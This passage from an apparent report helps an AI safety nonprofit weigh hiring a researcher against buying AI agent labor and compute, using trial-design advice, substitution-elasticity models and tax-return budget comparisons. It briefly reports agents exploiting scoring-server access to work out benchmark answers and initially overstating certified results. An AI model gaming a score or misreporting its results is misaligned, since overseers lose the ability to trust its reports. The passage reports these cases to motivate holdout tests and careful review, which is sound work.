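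Opus 4.8 is also no longer among the strongest models. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that it scored 10 percent on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, while GPT-6 Astra's developer reports a score of 65 percent. They also describe ScientistTwo, a Google system that uses Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments and costs about $3,800 per problem on average. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers on a par with accepted ones. But Google evaluated its own system, and every problem came with a dataset and an automatic score, so this success resembles Anthropic's more than it contradicts the two rejections. Epoch AI's trial of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra showed that newer models still have difficulty in some cases.

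### Output that nobody has time to read

In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment, a very small team used a lot of AI labor. They paid $800 a month for four AI subscriptions, and they estimate that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at metered API prices. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed programs of laboratory experiments.

Checking those 53 items at three days each would take one person about 160 working days, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too few. At the example nonprofit's $120 an hour, that review would cost about $154,000, ten times the metered token bill. The experiment had no human comparison group, and its work was in optimization theory and physical science, so it can't show that the agents matched a larger staff. It does show that two people can get far more candidate results than they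 can vouch for.

Some of those results needed correcting. The agents first reported that they had certified lower bounds for 269 of 289 optimization problems. Agents later audited the work and found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected, and the final count was 203. It counts in the agents' favor that they caught the error themselves, but a safety group that had published the first number would have had to withdraw it.

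Adding agents as reviewers helps less than adding the same number of independent reviewers, because similar models tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes.

Software teams have the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with AI involvement, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. The review rate fell more sharply among "fleet operators", the contributors who run many agents at once, from about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30 percent.

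Reviewing AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when the code came from an AI. So the number of code changes or paper drafts is a poor measure of what a small team has achieved. A director should count only finished work, such as an evaluation that a developer has used or a result that another group has built on.

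### What the evidence supports for each kind of safety work

The tests point to different answers for different parts of a researcher's job.

| Kind of work | Example | Evidence | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with a checkable score | Training a model to stop agreeing with users' mistakes | Agents beat researchers in both Anthropic studies | Build several good benchmarks, keep one hidden, look for cheating |
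| Engineering | Writing the code that runs an experiment on rented GPUs | Agents needed almost no help in Kirgis and colleagues' test | Review the code and decide whether it tests the right thing |
| Open-ended research | Devising a new test for deception | The original authors rejected both agent papers | Choose the approach and decide when to abandon it |
| Conceptual work | Deciding what should count as a lie by a model | No direct test; agents produced plausible theory in mathematical fields | Nearly all of the judging |
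| Work resting on trust and relationships | Evaluating an unreleased model inside an AI company | No direct test; the case for people rests on argument | Negotiate access, protect secrets and answer for the findings |

Conceptual safety work lacks the proof checkers that made some of the swarm's mathematics trustworthy. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automating such research is dangerous because flawed human judgment lets errors pass unnoticed. An agent could still help by listing objections to an argument or finding earlier papers that made it. But a director who asked agents for ten new theories of how models come to deceive people would have no easy way to tell the good ones from the rest.

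Some work is limited by trust rather than by inference. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold it back more than a lack of AI capability does. The paper is about the whole field, but the same reasoning applies to a single evaluation team. Before outsiders can test an unreleased model, the AI company must agree to it, and it will want to know who will see confidential information and who is responsible if it leaks. Agents can write and run the tests once the company has agreed.

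A small team also can't easily take responsibility for more output. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a person who signs off on a claim they can't check provides no real safeguard. A lone evaluator who signed off on 50 agent-written reports a month would be in that position. Policy groups should be especially careful about trading staff for compute, because much of their value comes from officials who know their staff and call them for advice.

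Most jobs mix these kinds of work. The example nonprofit wants its new researcher to devise tests for deception, build them and improve its lie detector. Agents look strong at building the tests and improving the detector, but weak at devising tests. Before running any trial, the director can write down how many hours a week the new researcher would spend on each task. If devising tests would take most of the week, the published evidence favors hiring the researcher.

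### A trial the director can run

Published results can't settle the question for one organization, and neither can expert opinion. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their own collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents then finished all the engineering. A director who wants to know what agents would do for her group has to test them on its work, in a trial like this one:

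1. List tasks that the new researcher would do in the first year, in proportion to the hours each kind would take, and draw the trial tasks from the list at random. Choose questions whose answers aren't public.
2. Give each side the same total budget per task, including staff time at its loaded cost.
3. Write down before starting how each side will choose the result it submits, and log every run from the moment it begins.
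4. Add a simple baseline, in which one agent with no special setup gets the same token budget as the full agent system.
5. Remove names and give the results to reviewers who didn't do the work and don't know which side produced which.

The director can set the budget at $2,460, the researcher's cost for the 20-hour task in the earlier calculation. If a staff member spends eight hours directing agents and checking their work, $1,500 is left for tokens and compute. The researcher should also be free to use AI tools, paid for out of the same $2,460, because a new employee would use them too.

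The result depends on who does the tasks. A finalist for the job, doing them as a paid work trial, is the closest match to the eventual hire but won't yet know the organization's code. An existing researcher will work faster than a new hire would in the first several months. The director should note whether the person chosen is likely to overstate or understate a new hire's performance.

With a large inference budget, a team of specialized agents can make 50 attempts, and it will often beat a single attempt merely because it had more chances. A fair baseline is one plain agent, restarted until it has used the same number of tokens and supported by the same number of staff hours. If the plain agent does as well, the nonprofit can drop the more complicated system.

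Failed runs need the same care. Agents can produce dozens of attempts, and a report that shows only the best one hides how much was spent and how much luck was involved. Outside groups often can't reconstruct what happened. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. The example nonprofit should keep the code, seeds and records of every run in its own trial, including the failures. For scored tasks, it should also hold back a test that the agents can't query, since unlimited access to the scoring server let Anthropic's agents work out the answers.

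The log should include every time a person steps in. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) did this in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, in which one agent redesigned an image-recognition model over ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours. They published a table of every intervention, such as telling the agent to put new structural ideas ahead of adjusting settings when its progress stalled. Such help takes a researcher's time, so it belongs in the agents' costs.

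Their experiment also shows why a short trial can mislead. One early idea accounted for about 80 percent of the agent's total improvement on a standard set of small images. A director who measured only the weeks around that idea would have greatly overestimated the agent's progress over the rest of the year.

Blind review is hard because agents have a recognizable style. Both graders in Kirgis and colleagues' test complained about dense, unclear prose. A short fixed template for results would hide some of that style, and the director can ask reviewers to guess which side produced each result. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the review wasn't really blind. For each task, the reviewers should say whether either result is good enough to use and which they would rather build on.

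### How many tasks before cancelling a hire

A tie in a small trial is weak evidence that agents can replace the hire, because small trials often miss real differences. The director must decide how much worse the agents could be before she would regret choosing them. Suppose she would accept agents if reviewers preferred their work in at least 40 percent of comparisons, because she can stop paying for them in any month. She then cancels the hire only if the agents win so often that there would be less than a one in 20 chance of them doing at least that well if their true rate were 40 percent or less.

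| Tasks compared | Wins the agents need | Chance of passing if the two are equally good | Chance if agents truly win 60% | Chance if agents truly win 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 13% | 42% | 77% |
| 40 | 22 | 32% | 79% | 99% |
| 160 | 75 | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |

Twenty tasks are enough only if the agents are much better than the researcher. Forty is a reasonable minimum if the director expects them to be moderately better. If the agents and the researcher are equally good, she needs about 160 tasks to have a strong chance of showing that the agents are acceptable, and no number of tasks could prove that they are at least as good as the researcher.

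These numbers are based on the assumption that the tasks are independent. Ten experiments on the same lie detector may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so she would learn less from them than from ten experiments in different projects. She should spread the tasks over as many projects as she can.

Cost limits how many tasks a small organization can include in the trial. If it needed each task done once anyway, the trial would add only the cost of the second version. At $2,460 each, 20 tasks would add $49,200, 40 would add $98,400, and 160 would add $393,600, which is more than the researcher costs in a year. Running the simple baseline on every task would double these figures, so the director might run it on only ten. Shorter tasks would make the trial cheaper, but agents do better on short tasks, so a trial of two-hour tasks would overstate how well they could handle a researcher's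 longer projects.

A ten-person nonprofit can't run a trial of this size on open-ended research, because it won't finish 40 such projects in several years. Grading would also be slow. Expert graders took days to review each paper in Kirgis and colleagues' test, which is why it included only two papers. The director can't show by experiment that agents would replace a researcher whose main job is choosing research directions, so she shouldn't cancel that hire based on a trial that covered only coding and benchmarks.

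She also needs to check whether her staff can supply the hours that the trial used. At 20 hours a task, one researcher would finish about 92 tasks a year. Agents would need eight hours of staff time per task, or 736 hours for the same number. That is nearly three hours a week for each of the six existing researchers over 46 working weeks. If the researchers don't have that time, the agents can't replace the hire, even if the agents do better in every comparison in the trial.

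A new model can overturn the result within months. When one comes out, the director can run only the agents again and pay reviewers to compare their results with the researcher's earlier ones. The researcher's results remain a valid standard as long as the director keeps the tasks private.

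## Dividing the budget between people, AI labor and experiments

The director can learn from a trial whether agents could do the work of one particular hire, but not how much to spend on them, because a group may get good value from its first $50,000 of AI labor and waste the next $50,000. Economists' rule for this kind of choice is to move money from where it adds least to where it adds most, until an extra dollar would add the same amount of useful research whether spent on people, AI labor or experiment compute.

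### The last dollar and the average dollar

Agents' average results can look good long after extra spending on them has stopped being worthwhile. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500, to cut training time by 1 percent. Agents made cheaper progress at first, but their gains soon shrank. The table uses invented numbers that follow the same pattern.

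| Total spent | Cut in training time, agents alone | Added by agents' last $500 | Added by $500 of a researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 0.90% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| $1,500 | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| $2,000 | 1.10% | 0.05% | 0.20% |

After $2,000, the agents have cut training time by 1.10 percent and a researcher would have cut it by 0.80 percent, so the agents are still better on average. But their last $500 added a quarter of what a researcher would have added. The director should have switched to a researcher after $1,000. With $2,750 to spend, she would cut training time by 1.10 percent with agents alone, or by 1.60 percent if she spent $1,000 on agents and the rest on a researcher.

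In this example, people and agents break even at $2,750, which is the expenditure horizon. The switch from agents to people should come earlier, when an additional dollar would add as much spent on either. METR's argument for switching at that earlier point assumes that people find further improvements as easily after the agents have finished as they did before.

METR put the real horizons at $3,000 or less after spending more than $10,000 on agents. The Decoder compares this with about $250,000 of human effort on the contest. It also notes that the newest models in the test were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so later models may get further. The test did not include researchers working with agents, which is how a small nonprofit would normally use agents.

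Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain if it looks for the same kinds of improvement both times. METR therefore expects an agent's advantage to depend on how much agent work a problem has already received. A group that has used agents heavily on its lie detector should expect less from the next dollar it spends on them than its past results suggest.

The average contribution of current researchers is also a poor guide to what the next hire will add. A seventh researcher may add less than any of the other six because they will all share the director's attention and the GPUs. Someone with a skill the group lacks may add more.

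*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a result that gives the director a rough check on her current budget. If an organization has divided its money well, and doubling every input would double output, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output would grow with 1 percent more of that input. The example nonprofit spends $2.58 million on staff, experiment compute and AI labor, and 3.1 percent of that is AI labor. If the split is right, 10 percent more AI labor, or another $8,000, should add about 0.3 percent to the group's output. If her researchers believe it would add 1 percent, she is spending too little on AI labor.

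### Cheaper AI labor may not need a larger share

When AI labor becomes cheaper, it seems natural to give it more of the budget. Whether that is right depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. A standard formula for output with two inputs and a constant σ is:

Output = [a × H^((σ−1)/σ) + b × A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

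H is the amount of human work, A is the amount of AI labor, and the weights a and b represent how much each matters. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to H^a × A^b, where a and b add up to 1.

Let P_H and P_A be the prices of one unit of each. The best split then follows in four steps:

1. One more unit of human work adds output in proportion to a × H^(−1/σ). One more unit of AI labor adds output in proportion to b × A^(−1/σ).
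2. The last dollar on each must add the same amount, so a × H^(−1/σ) / P_H = b × A^(−1/σ) / P_A.
3. Rearranging gives the ratio of quantities: A/H = (b/a)^σ × (P_H/P_A)^σ.
4. Multiplying both sides by P_A/P_H gives the ratio of spending: (P_A × A)/(P_H × H) = (b/a)^σ × (P_H/P_A)^(σ−1).

If AI labor becomes ten times cheaper and the weights stay fixed, the ratio of AI spending to salary spending changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1). A simpler ten-person organization might have a fixed budget of $3 million and spend $2.7 million of it on people and $0.3 million on AI labor.

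| σ | Change in spending ratio | Spending on AI labor | Spending on people | Staff it can pay | AI labor, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 times | $0.10 million | $2.90 million | 10.7 | 3.4 times as much |
| 1 | None | $0.30 million | $2.70 million | 10 | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 10 times | $1.58 million | $1.42 million | 5.3 | 53 times as much |

In every row the organization uses more AI labor than before. At σ = 0.5, people and agents mostly complement each other. The organization soon has all the agent work its staff can use, so it spends the savings on staff. At σ = 2, agents can do much of what staff do, and the best budget funds about half as many people.

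The price in this calculation is the cost of useful AI labor, so a better model has the same effect as a price cut. If a new model doubles the share of attempts that pass review and costs the same per attempt, each accepted result costs half as much. Cheaper tokens alone lower that cost much less when review makes up most of it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from earlier research that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, yields about 16 to 35 percent more AI labor from the same number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At equal token prices, a dollar would buy 11 to 120 times as much AI labor with the newer model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. The range is also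 too wide to base a budget on.

Better models can also change the weights a and b. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress as having two separate effects. AI does more research per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. A model that became able to devise good tests for deception would have the second effect. AI labor might then warrant a larger share of the budget even at σ = 0.5, although b/a would have to rise tenfold just to cancel the effect of a tenfold price cut on the spending ratio.

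### Agents can raise the GPU bill

Experiment compute is a third input, and agents can use a lot of it. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents had constant access to four machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, and experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was inefficient and that a better one would cost much less.

If the example nonprofit's agents divided their spending the same way, only $22,000 to $66,000 of the uncommitted $220,000 could go to tokens, and the rest would go to GPUs. A director who put all $220,000 into tokens would have agents proposing experiments she couldn't afford to run. If cheaper agents led her researchers to run three times as many experiments, spending on experiment compute would grow from $300,000 to $900,000, or 30 percent of the budget.

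AI labor can also reduce the compute needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) explains why economists might or might not expect labor to substitute for compute. More thought can replace some experiments, because researchers can choose better ones and test ideas at small scale first. But ideas eventually need testing, and some tests need a lot of compute.

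Suppose an agent has ten candidate experiments that cost $60 each. If it spends $50 on tokens to compare them and then runs the best three, the group pays $230 instead of $600. The agent has little reason to do this if GPU time looks free, so the director should give each agent run a fixed GPU allowance that counts toward the run's cost. To check the balance, the director can ask whether the group learned more from the last $1,000 of GPU time than it would have from another $1,000 of AI labor or of a researcher's time.

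### Reviewer hours limit useful AI labor

Each attempt also takes r hours to review, so staff who can give R hours a year to review can check at most R/r attempts. Tokens spent beyond that point produce work that nobody reads. If the nonprofit's eight technical staff each review for ten hours a week, they can check about 1,840 attempts a year and accept about 460. The $80,000 the nonprofit already spends on AI labor buys enough tokens for about 1,840 attempts, so it has reached the limit. At that limit, AI labor and review are used in fixed proportions, as if σ were 0, and cheaper tokens don't change how much the group can finish.

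The director can raise the limit in several ways:

| Change | Extra attempts a year | Extra accepted results | Extra tokens and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another $100,000 of tokens, same reviewers | 0 | 0 | Wasted |
| Review time falls from two hours to one | 1,840 | 460 | $184,000 |
| Acceptance rises from 25% to 50% | 0 | 460 | $0 |
| A new researcher spends half their hours reviewing | 460 | 115 | $46,000 |

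Better task descriptions and automatic checks are therefore worth funding before more tokens. If these improvements halved review time, the organization could usefully spend most of the uncommitted $220,000 on agents.

An additional hour of review covers half an attempt, which yields an eighth of an accepted result on average. If each accepted result saves the $2,460 that a researcher would have cost, the hour produces about $308 of value and uses $50 of tokens and compute. The remaining $258 or so is more than twice the cost of the reviewer's time. As long as the nonprofit wants more results of this kind, cheap agents strengthen the case for hiring someone who can check them.

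*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation could change both the need for human checking and people's capacity to do it. Automated research produces more code and experiments for people to check. An organization that cuts researchers has fewer people to check them, and those who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents can also free researchers from routine work and help with some of the checking. The paper recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as compute. A nonprofit could learn much of this from a two-week time log twice a year.

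### What researchers know about σ

No study has estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and AI labor in safety research. The available figures are for other pairs of inputs, mostly at frontier companies.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They measured how strongly compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and people replace each other easily.

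Then they used the same data but measured compute as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Chips became cheaper over the decade, but the models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive. With this unit, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and large experiments can hardly replace each other.

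Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much. They describe their robustness checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated compute prices another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Below 1, spending shifts away from the input that became cheaper. They also assumed that AI contributed no research labor before 2025, so the estimates can't show how well agents replace people.

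Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 to estimate a different σ, the one between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. Assuming researchers had spent half their time coding, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled their code output if the two kinds of work were perfect complements. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to have become about 114 times faster, with researchers spending only 3.5 percent of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

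Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions, and he lists several reasons for doubt himself. AI-written code may be longer for the same function, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. His rough central estimate is that AI made code 1.83 times as long. After correcting for this, his formulas at σ = 0.3 require coding to be only about 20 times faster, with 11 percent of time spent on it. Those figures are still extreme but much less absurd, so the lower limit of 0.5 on σ is not firm.

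Kwa's formula is still useful for judging claims that agents will multiply a small team's output. Suppose the nonprofit's researchers spend half their time coding and agents make that part five times faster. If they reallocate their time well, each researcher's output rises by much less than a factor of five. It reaches 1.9 times its previous level at σ = 0.5, 2.2 times at σ = 1 and 3 times at σ = 2.

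Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results, but note that this would be expensive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks is below 1. Its model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute limits research.

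### How far company figures apply to a small nonprofit

Frontier companies' spending is a poor guide for AI safety organizations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A σ above 1 would produce that growth, but the growth would also appear if better models had taken over new tasks or if the share had started near zero. OpenAI also has far more staff who can check agents' work than a safety organization does, and it doesn't pay list prices.

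The formula assumes that an organization can change its budget in small steps, but a ten-person group can't hire 0.7 of a person, except perhaps as a part-time contractor, and one salary is about 7 percent of its annual budget. Companies can also measure much of their progress by how well a model performs, while a safety nonprofit's best work may be a warning that changes one developer's plans.

The reason Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ is the part of their work that best applies to safety organizations. A group that studies small open models can keep its experiments the same size as chips get cheaper, so it may find it fairly easy to substitute between people and compute. A group that tests each new frontier model has to use whatever size of model companies release, so it probably can't substitute between people and experiments as easily.

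### Choosing between a hire and an equal sum

Since σ could plausibly be 0.5 or 2, and the best AI budget in the earlier table ranged from $0.10 million to $1.58 million, a director should work from what she can observe in her own group:

1. Find out what work is waiting for. If drafts and code sit unread, reviewer time is scarce. If finished experiment scripts sit in a queue, experiment compute is scarce. AI labor is scarce only if staff have clear tasks that nobody has started and enough time to check the results.
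2. Ask senior staff how much more progress the group would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Cunningham and colleagues propose this question for managers at AI companies.
3. Price the hire in full, including experiment compute, and list what the same sum would buy in AI labor and GPUs within the limit on reviewer hours.
4. Put both options on a calendar and count only useful months.
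5. Add the expected cost of having to reverse each choice.

The answers to the survey question give a rough idea of σ. Suppose a researcher expects 1.3 times as much progress with twice the people, 1.2 times with twice the compute and 2 times with both. If σ were 1, doubling both would give 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 times as much progress. An answer above 1.56, like this researcher's 2, means that people and compute depend on each other, and a lower one means that they can replace each other. These answers are guesses, and researchers may favor whatever they personally lack. The director can ask the same question about AI labor instead of experiment compute.

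For the example nonprofit, a hire costs $270,000 a year, including experiment compute. If the search takes four months and the new researcher needs three more to become productive, the nonprofit gets five productive months, or about 770 hours, in the first year after deciding to hire. It doesn't pay the salary during the search, which leaves about $73,000 for agents or GPU time.

Ending a job is harder than canceling a subscription. Suppose the director sees a 30 percent chance that better agents will make the role unnecessary within a year, and that ending the job would take three months of loaded cost, or $55,000. The expected cost is $16,500, so she should make an offer only if the hire seems worth at least that much more than agents. A one-year contract would reduce this cost, though it may put off good candidates.

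Turning down a candidate can be just as hard to undo. The director can renew a subscription she canceled last month, but a strong candidate who has taken another job may not return for years. New staff also need time to learn to review the group's work, so she can't quickly add experienced reviewers if agents improve and review becomes the main limit. These are reasons to hire slightly before the shortage becomes severe.

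### An evaluations group

An evaluations group needs tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most tasks behind its original time-horizon measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones as models improved.

Measuring how long people take to complete tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. Suppose a group wants 50 tasks and pays three contractors $100 an hour each to attempt every one. Eight-hour tasks would cost $120,000 and 40-hour tasks $600,000. Agents can write much of the software for a task, but they can't replace the contractors, because the goal is to measure human time. METR avoided this cost in its NanoGPT test by interviewing two contributors, and accepted a much rougher estimate.

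If companies donate tokens, a group like this should use them until they stop being useful and spend its cash elsewhere. An extra $220,000 would pay for human attempts on about 18 of the 40-hour tasks. If the group has fewer than 18 good task ideas waiting, it should instead hire someone who can design tasks. If it has many more ideas than it can test, it should spend the money on contractors. Either way, someone has to read the transcripts for signs that a model cheated, so the group should reserve staff time for this before it adds more runs.

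### A university lab

A lab head's scarcest resource is often the time she can give each student. Suppose she spends five hours a week meeting individually with five doctoral students. Adding a sixth within the same five hours would reduce each student's time from 60 minutes to 50. If the new student costs $90,000 a year for five years, including tuition and indirect costs, she is committing $450,000 based on a guess about what the field will need in year five.

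The lab also gets 40,000 GPU-hours a year on a shared cluster, and its students use 35,000 of them. If agents let the students run 50% more experiments, they would need 52,500. Renting the additional 12,500 hours at $2.50 each would cost $31,250, and agent subscriptions at $200 a month for each student would cost $12,000 a year. Together, these would cost less than half as much as a sixth student's first year.

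The lab head should therefore start with the subscriptions and the GPU hours, if her grants allow it, and see whether the five students finish more work that she trusts. But she should still take a sixth student if the candidate is strong and she has time to advise them, because training researchers is part of a university's purpose, and a good student can lead projects and check agents' work by the third year.

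### A policy group

A policy group can usefully spend only a little on AI labor. Suppose eight analysts each spend five hours a week checking memos drafted by agents, and each memo uses $10 of tokens and takes three hours to check. In 46 weeks they could check about 610 memos, which would use about $6,100 of tokens. That is more memos than officials want, so even this budget may be too large.

Sorting large numbers of documents is easier to check. An agent could classify 5,000 public comments on a proposed rule for perhaps $2,500, and an analyst could check a random sample of 200 in about 17 hours. This work is worth paying for when needed, but it wouldn't use up a large annual budget.

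With another $220,000, the group should usually hire an analyst. Its work is limited by how much officials trust it, and a new analyst may need a year or more to earn that trust, so the group should hire before the need is urgent. The director should choose someone for judgment and contacts rather than writing speed, since agents can already produce more drafts than the staff can check.

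## What safety organizations and university groups now spend

The director can also compare her split with the budgets of similar organizations. Most US nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. It sorts spending into about two dozen lines, such as salaries, travel and information technology. No line is specifically for AI labor or experiment compute, so she has to estimate both.

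Some safety groups don't file their own returns. A university lab's spending is part of the university's accounts, and the UK AI Security Institute's is part of a government department's. A fiscally sponsored project, which operates under another charity's legal status, appears only in the sponsor's return. FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that researches AI safety and runs events and a co-working space, was fiscally sponsored for most of 2022, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

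### Three returns compared

FAR.AI's 2024 figures in the table come from Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings. Redwood Research's 2022 figures come from *Redwood Research Group Inc*, on a similar site called Intellispect. Siviq also has a tax return from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts how AI will develop.

| | FAR.AI, 2024 | Redwood Research, 2022 | AI Futures Project, one year |
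|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $8,602,996 | $12,759,191 | $226,188 |
| Salaries, benefits and payroll tax | $2,264,469 (26%) | $5,498,396 (43%) | $184,661 (82%) |
| Information technology | $1,925,821 (22%) | $1,385,692 (11%) | $5,077 (2%) |
| Other fees for services | $972,870 (11%) | $1,260,055 (10%) | $918 (under 1%) |
| Office and other rent | $517,275 (6%) | $2,069,711 (16%) | $4,945 (2%) |
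| Grants to others | $1,460,000 (17%) | $0 | $0 |
| Employees | 22 | 38 | – |
| Staff cost per employee | $102,900 | $144,700 | – |
| Information technology per dollar of staff cost | $0.85 | $0.25 | $0.03 |

The example nonprofit spends 17 cents on experiment compute and AI labor for every dollar of staff cost, which is less than either technical group spent on information technology. The AI Futures Project's 3 cents is closer to what a policy group would need. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and gives grants, spent $139,321 of its $17.4 million on software and equipment in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. That is 0.8 percent of the total, or 1.4 percent without its grant program.

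FAR.AI's information technology costs were 22 percent of its total spending, but 27 percent of what remained after the $1.46 million it passed on to other researchers. If all of those costs had been for its $2.96 million technical research program, they would have made up 65 percent of the program's spending. Computing's share of FAR.AI's research spending is therefore probably well above 22 percent, though the return doesn't divide information technology costs by program.

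Redwood's return has a similar problem, because Redwood also ran Constellation, a co-working space for other organizations, in 2022. Much of its $2.07 million in rent was probably for people who didn't work on Redwood's research. A director who wants to compare her group with Redwood should first remove costs like these.

### Reading the lines

Cloud and API bills usually belong under information technology, which also covers software, websites, technical support and outside IT contractors. The return splits this line between programs and management, which can help a reader guess what it contains. FAR.AI assigned $1,924,102 to programs and only $1,719 to management. Ordinary office software for 22 people would cost a small fraction of $1.9 million, so most of the money probably paid for computing. An organization can also put cloud bills under office expenses or on a line it names itself,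 so it may have bought a lot of compute even if its information technology figure is low.

A nonprofit that buys a GPU server normally records it as equipment and spreads the cost over several years as depreciation, so a large purchase can have little effect on one year's reported spending. FAR.AI's equipment had cost $134,544 in total by the end of 2024, less than the price of one eight-GPU server of the kind researchers use to train large models. It must therefore have rented nearly all of its computing or received it free.

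Contractors' fees usually appear under other fees for services rather than salaries. FAR.AI states that it works with both employees and independent contractors. Counting only employees, it spent 32 percent of its total, excluding grants, on people. If everything on its line for other fees had also paid for people's work, that share would have been 45 percent, or $3.24 million. Contractor fees may be a large part of research costs at an evaluation organization that pays people to attempt its tasks.

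The form's headcount includes everyone who received a wage statement during the year, even those who worked for only a month. This explains why FAR.AI's staff cost per employee was just $102,900, although the return lists a research engineer who earned $135,342 before benefits. The headcount also leaves out contractors. Total spending per employee was $391,000 at FAR.AI and $336,000 at Redwood, but neither figure is the cost of adding one researcher.

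The section of the tax return that lists officers and highly paid staff is a better guide for a director estimating a salary. FAR.AI's research scientist earned $135,623, or $144,055 with the listed benefits. The technical staff who were named in METR's return and paid only by METR earned between $144,693 and $243,560 in 2024. These people are among the best-paid staff, so the figures overstate what a new researcher would cost.

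Some of FAR.AI's 2024 compute may have been for work it didn't lead. Its payroll that year included a director for a fiscally sponsored project, and its tax return describes "operational support" for outside researchers. Returns usually don't show how much of a sponsor's computing went to a sponsored project.

A donor's tax return sometimes describes what a grant was for, but records often trace the money only as far as an intermediary. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR.AI between 2022 and 2025. About 81 percent came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distribute money on behalf of many donors. Those totals don't show who chose to support FAR.AI or whether they wanted the money to pay for compute.

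### Salary shares over several years

The next table shows the salary share over time. FAR.AI's figures include benefits and payroll tax. The others cover only salaries, so their shares would be somewhat higher if they included those costs too. Redwood's figures come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* and METR's from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

| Organization | Year | Total spending | Staff cost | Share |
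|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $2.34 million | $0.67 million | 29% |
| Redwood Research | 2022 | $12.76 million | $5.06 million | 40% |
| Redwood Research | 2023 | $12.59 million | $3.32 million | 26% |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $2.92 million | $0.74 million | 25% |
| FAR.AI | 2023 | $2.80 million | $0.93 million | 33% |
| FAR.AI | 2024 | $8.60 million | $2.26 million | 26% |
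| METR | 2024 | $8.23 million | $4.08 million | 50% |

Excluding grants to others, FAR.AI's staff share of spending barely changed, falling from 34 to 32 percent. The organization seems to have moved money away from staff because those grants rose from $45,000 to $1.46 million in the same year. Redwood also seems, at first sight, to have moved money away from staff.

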